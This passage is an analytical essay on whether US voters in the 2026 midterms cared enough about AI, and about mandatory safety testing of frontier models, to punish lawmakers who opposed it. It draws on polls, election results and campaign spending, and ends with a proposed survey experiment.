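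Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) similarly found that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts named AI as the top priority for Congress. In January, the AI Policy Institute found 81% support for guardrails in competitive districts.

The table adds two October polls cited by Hashim and colleagues and one that Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, took around the election. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described that poll at a webinar, which Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. All figures are percentages.

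| Poll in 2026 | What voters named | AI | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, May | Biggest issue facing the country | 2 | Cost of living, 33 |
| Navigator Research, May | Top priority for Congress | 1 | Government corruption, 15 |
| Puck, June | Biggest issue facing the country | 1 | Cost of living, 29 |
| New York Times and Siena, October, in Hashim and colleagues | Most important issue for their vote | Under 0.5 (with data centres) | The economy, 22 |
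| Reuters and Ipsos, October, in Hashim and colleagues | Most important problem facing the country | 3 | Not given |
| Cygnal, November, in Mills | What drove their vote | 1 | Not given |

The economy was also a top issue for voters in other polls. In Gallup's October survey, the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In July, most voters wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about the economy, particularly prices (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*).

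These questions understate AI's importance in one respect, because a truck driver who expects a self-driving truck to replace him may well answer "jobs and the economy". Hashim and colleagues also point out that AI ranked above crime, gun policies and racism in the New York Times and Siena poll of battleground states. But the ranking rests on very few people, since under 1% of respondents chose AI, which would be fewer than ten people in a poll of 1,000.

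All of these figures cover AI as a whole, so the share who would name safety testing must be smaller. More people might say that testing matters to them if they weren't asked for their top issue. No published poll seems to have asked whether people would vote against a candidate who opposed testing. The nearest result comes from the Rainey Center, a think tank. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combined regulation with jobs, and voters can want candidates to have plans on dozens of issues without basing their vote on them.

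### Neither party owns the issue

An issue is more likely to affect how people vote when they think one party would handle it better. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. The two-point gap is well within the margin of error.

President Trump's unpopularity on AI did not give Democrats an advantage either. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, Fortune reported. At least 44% of adults (67 − 23) disapproved of Trump on AI but did not trust the Democrats more. A voter in that group who wanted mandatory testing had no obvious party to vote for.

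Many people also doubt that their vote would produce good rules. In May, YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), and about two-thirds thought that government policy certainly or probably would not make sure AI is used appropriately. Someone who expects the government to fail whoever wins has little reason to choose a candidate because the candidate promises safety testing.

### The parts of AI that voters notice

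AI affects voters more directly through data centres, electricity bills, jobs and their children's use of chatbots than through the release of an untested model. A family can see a data centre being built and notice a higher electricity bill, but will probably never hear about a test that stops a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Data centres became a campaign issue for local reasons. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes candidates in both parties running advertisements against data centres, and attributes public hostility to concerns about electricity rates, water use and job creation, which safety testing would not address.

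The share of workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). In an April Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helped. Of the areas listed in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), only privacy had a worse result, with 63% saying AI hurt it and 13% saying it helped. Anger about jobs or privacy may make people more willing to support any rule on AI companies, including safety tests, but a candidate could respond to it with retraining schemes or a privacy law without mentioning frontier models.

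### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, put them at 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. It lists concerns about job losses, utility bills linked to data centres, and children's safety with chatbots, but does not list testing.

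The result has simpler explanations. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states, found that most were exhausted and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). About four in ten meant their vote for Congress as a vote against him, and roughly half called the cost of living and government corruption crucial to their choice (EconoTimes, *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose*, 2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) had already found that 42% of registered voters thought of their vote as against Trump and 22% as for him. Economic concerns also came first in NBC's exit polls (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, 2026).

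Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), in the AI news publication Transformer, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. This judgement is more credible because Hashim has argued for strong regulation and had reason to claim the election as a victory for it. Hashim and two colleagues take a middle position in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), suggesting that AI touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and corruption.

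The exit polls show that an issue can matter to voters without changing their vote. AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). That is compatible with Cygnal's 1%, because voters can call many issues a major factor but name only one as the main reason. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

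Voters acted on their views when they could vote on data centres directly. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour of them, with little difference between Democratic and Republican areas, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills. An issue does not have to be salient for people to vote on it in a referendum, because those who came to vote on something else can answer that question too. The results show that broad hostility to data centres was real, and they suggest that a referendum would also be a good way to measure support for AI testing.

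The published results don't show whether testing in particular influenced anyone's vote. The pollsters asked about AI or data centres, and no ballot measure concerned frontier models. Cygnal's respondents included AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. A crackdown could equally mean testing, higher taxes or a ban on new data centres.

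### How the campaign money fared

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed strict rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from investors and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and had reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

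The fund's largest known target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. It spent $8.2 million, 29% of its total, opposing his bid for Congress, and he lost. The result does not show that voters rejected regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Both leading candidates ended up supporting regulation, which left voters who cared about the issue with little to choose between.

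Groups that favour safety rules raised money late in the campaign. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Some of the money for safety rules also came from the AI industry. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a fund supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047.

After the election, Hashim wrote that the safety groups had "won big" and that Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. These results are weak evidence of what voters wanted. The fund could have lost one race in a Democratic landslide whatever it stood for, and campaign funds often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. The spending could still influence lawmakers, who may now be less afraid that the industry will spend money to defeat them.

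### The case that lawmakers can ignore the majority

Large majorities have supported safety tests in polls since at least 2024, but at the end of 2026 no American law required a frontier model to pass one. Lawmakers who did nothing faced little electoral risk, because about 1% of voters named AI as their main concern, neither party had an advantage on it, and Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican.

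Voters would also find it hard to punish a lawmaker for blocking a testing bill, because most would not know it had happened. A lawmaker can support "testing" in a speech, vote to make it voluntary and still appear to agree with the majority. The September accord, in which companies promised to hire their own auditors, might satisfy many people who have never thought about who should choose the auditor.

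The Senate's vote after Sandy Hook suggests that even a terrible event may not be enough to turn a popular policy into law.

### The case that opposition is risky

An issue can become important to voters much faster than their opinions about it can change. Most voters already think companies should test their AI models, so if an AI system caused a disaster, they would only need to find out which legislators had voted against requiring tests to vote on the issue.

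Suppose 80% of voters support mandatory tests, 10% oppose them, and a disaster leads 3% of supporters to choose a candidate based on the issue. A candidate who favours tests then gains 2.4% of the electorate, enough to decide a close race. Opponents would cancel that out only if 24% of them also voted on the issue. That might be realistic for guns, but it is hard to imagine for AI testing, which only a few percent of people strongly oppose. Brad Carson, who leads Public First's network, makes a similar argument, describing politics as "stitching together intense voters", however few they are.

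In a Politico poll cited in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it almost certain.

Politicians have acted as though opposing rules was somewhat risky. In mid-September 2026, Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, but two weeks later he signed the accord with the AI companies. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Even Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. This is only indirect evidence that they feared voters, because the summer's security incidents might have persuaded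 some of them on the merits.

The two cases are partly compatible. Politicians who openly oppose all testing probably take a risk, because a rival could use that position against them after an incident and hardly any voters would reward it. They can probably support a weak version safely, because few voters follow the difference between a voluntary audit and a test that can stop a release. Low salience may therefore affect how strict a law is more than whether Congress passes one.

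### What would settle it

The new Congress should provide some evidence. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to examine how companies test models before release, and whether the government's testing office has the capacity and independence to do its work. Hashim predicts that a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models will pass in the first months of 2027. Democrats have 55 senators and 256 House members. They would need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans.

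States may also act. After the election, California officials proposed measures including independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The next election would be better evidence of whether voters act on the issue than the passage of a law, since lawmakers might pass one because they were alarmed themselves. If members who voted against mandatory tests did no worse in 2028 than members of the same party who voted for them in similar districts, it would be because few voters gave the issue much weight. If they did worse only where opponents had advertised the vote, or only after a serious incident, opposing tests would carry a real electoral risk, but only under those conditions.

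Pollsters could get an answer sooner with an experiment. They could describe two candidates, tell a random half of respondents that one of them opposes mandatory testing, and compare that candidate's support between the halves. Close races turn on small shifts, so the sample would have to be large. For a margin of error of three points on the difference, with support near 50% and a design effect of 1.5, each half would need

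1.96² × 2 × 0.25 × 1.5/0.03² ≈ 3,200 people.

Researchers could also add a recent AI disaster to the description for a randomly chosen group of respondents, to test whether attention to the issue means the position loses the candidate more votes. Interviewing the same voters before and after a real incident would be better, because people reading about an imaginary disaster may not react as they would to a real one.
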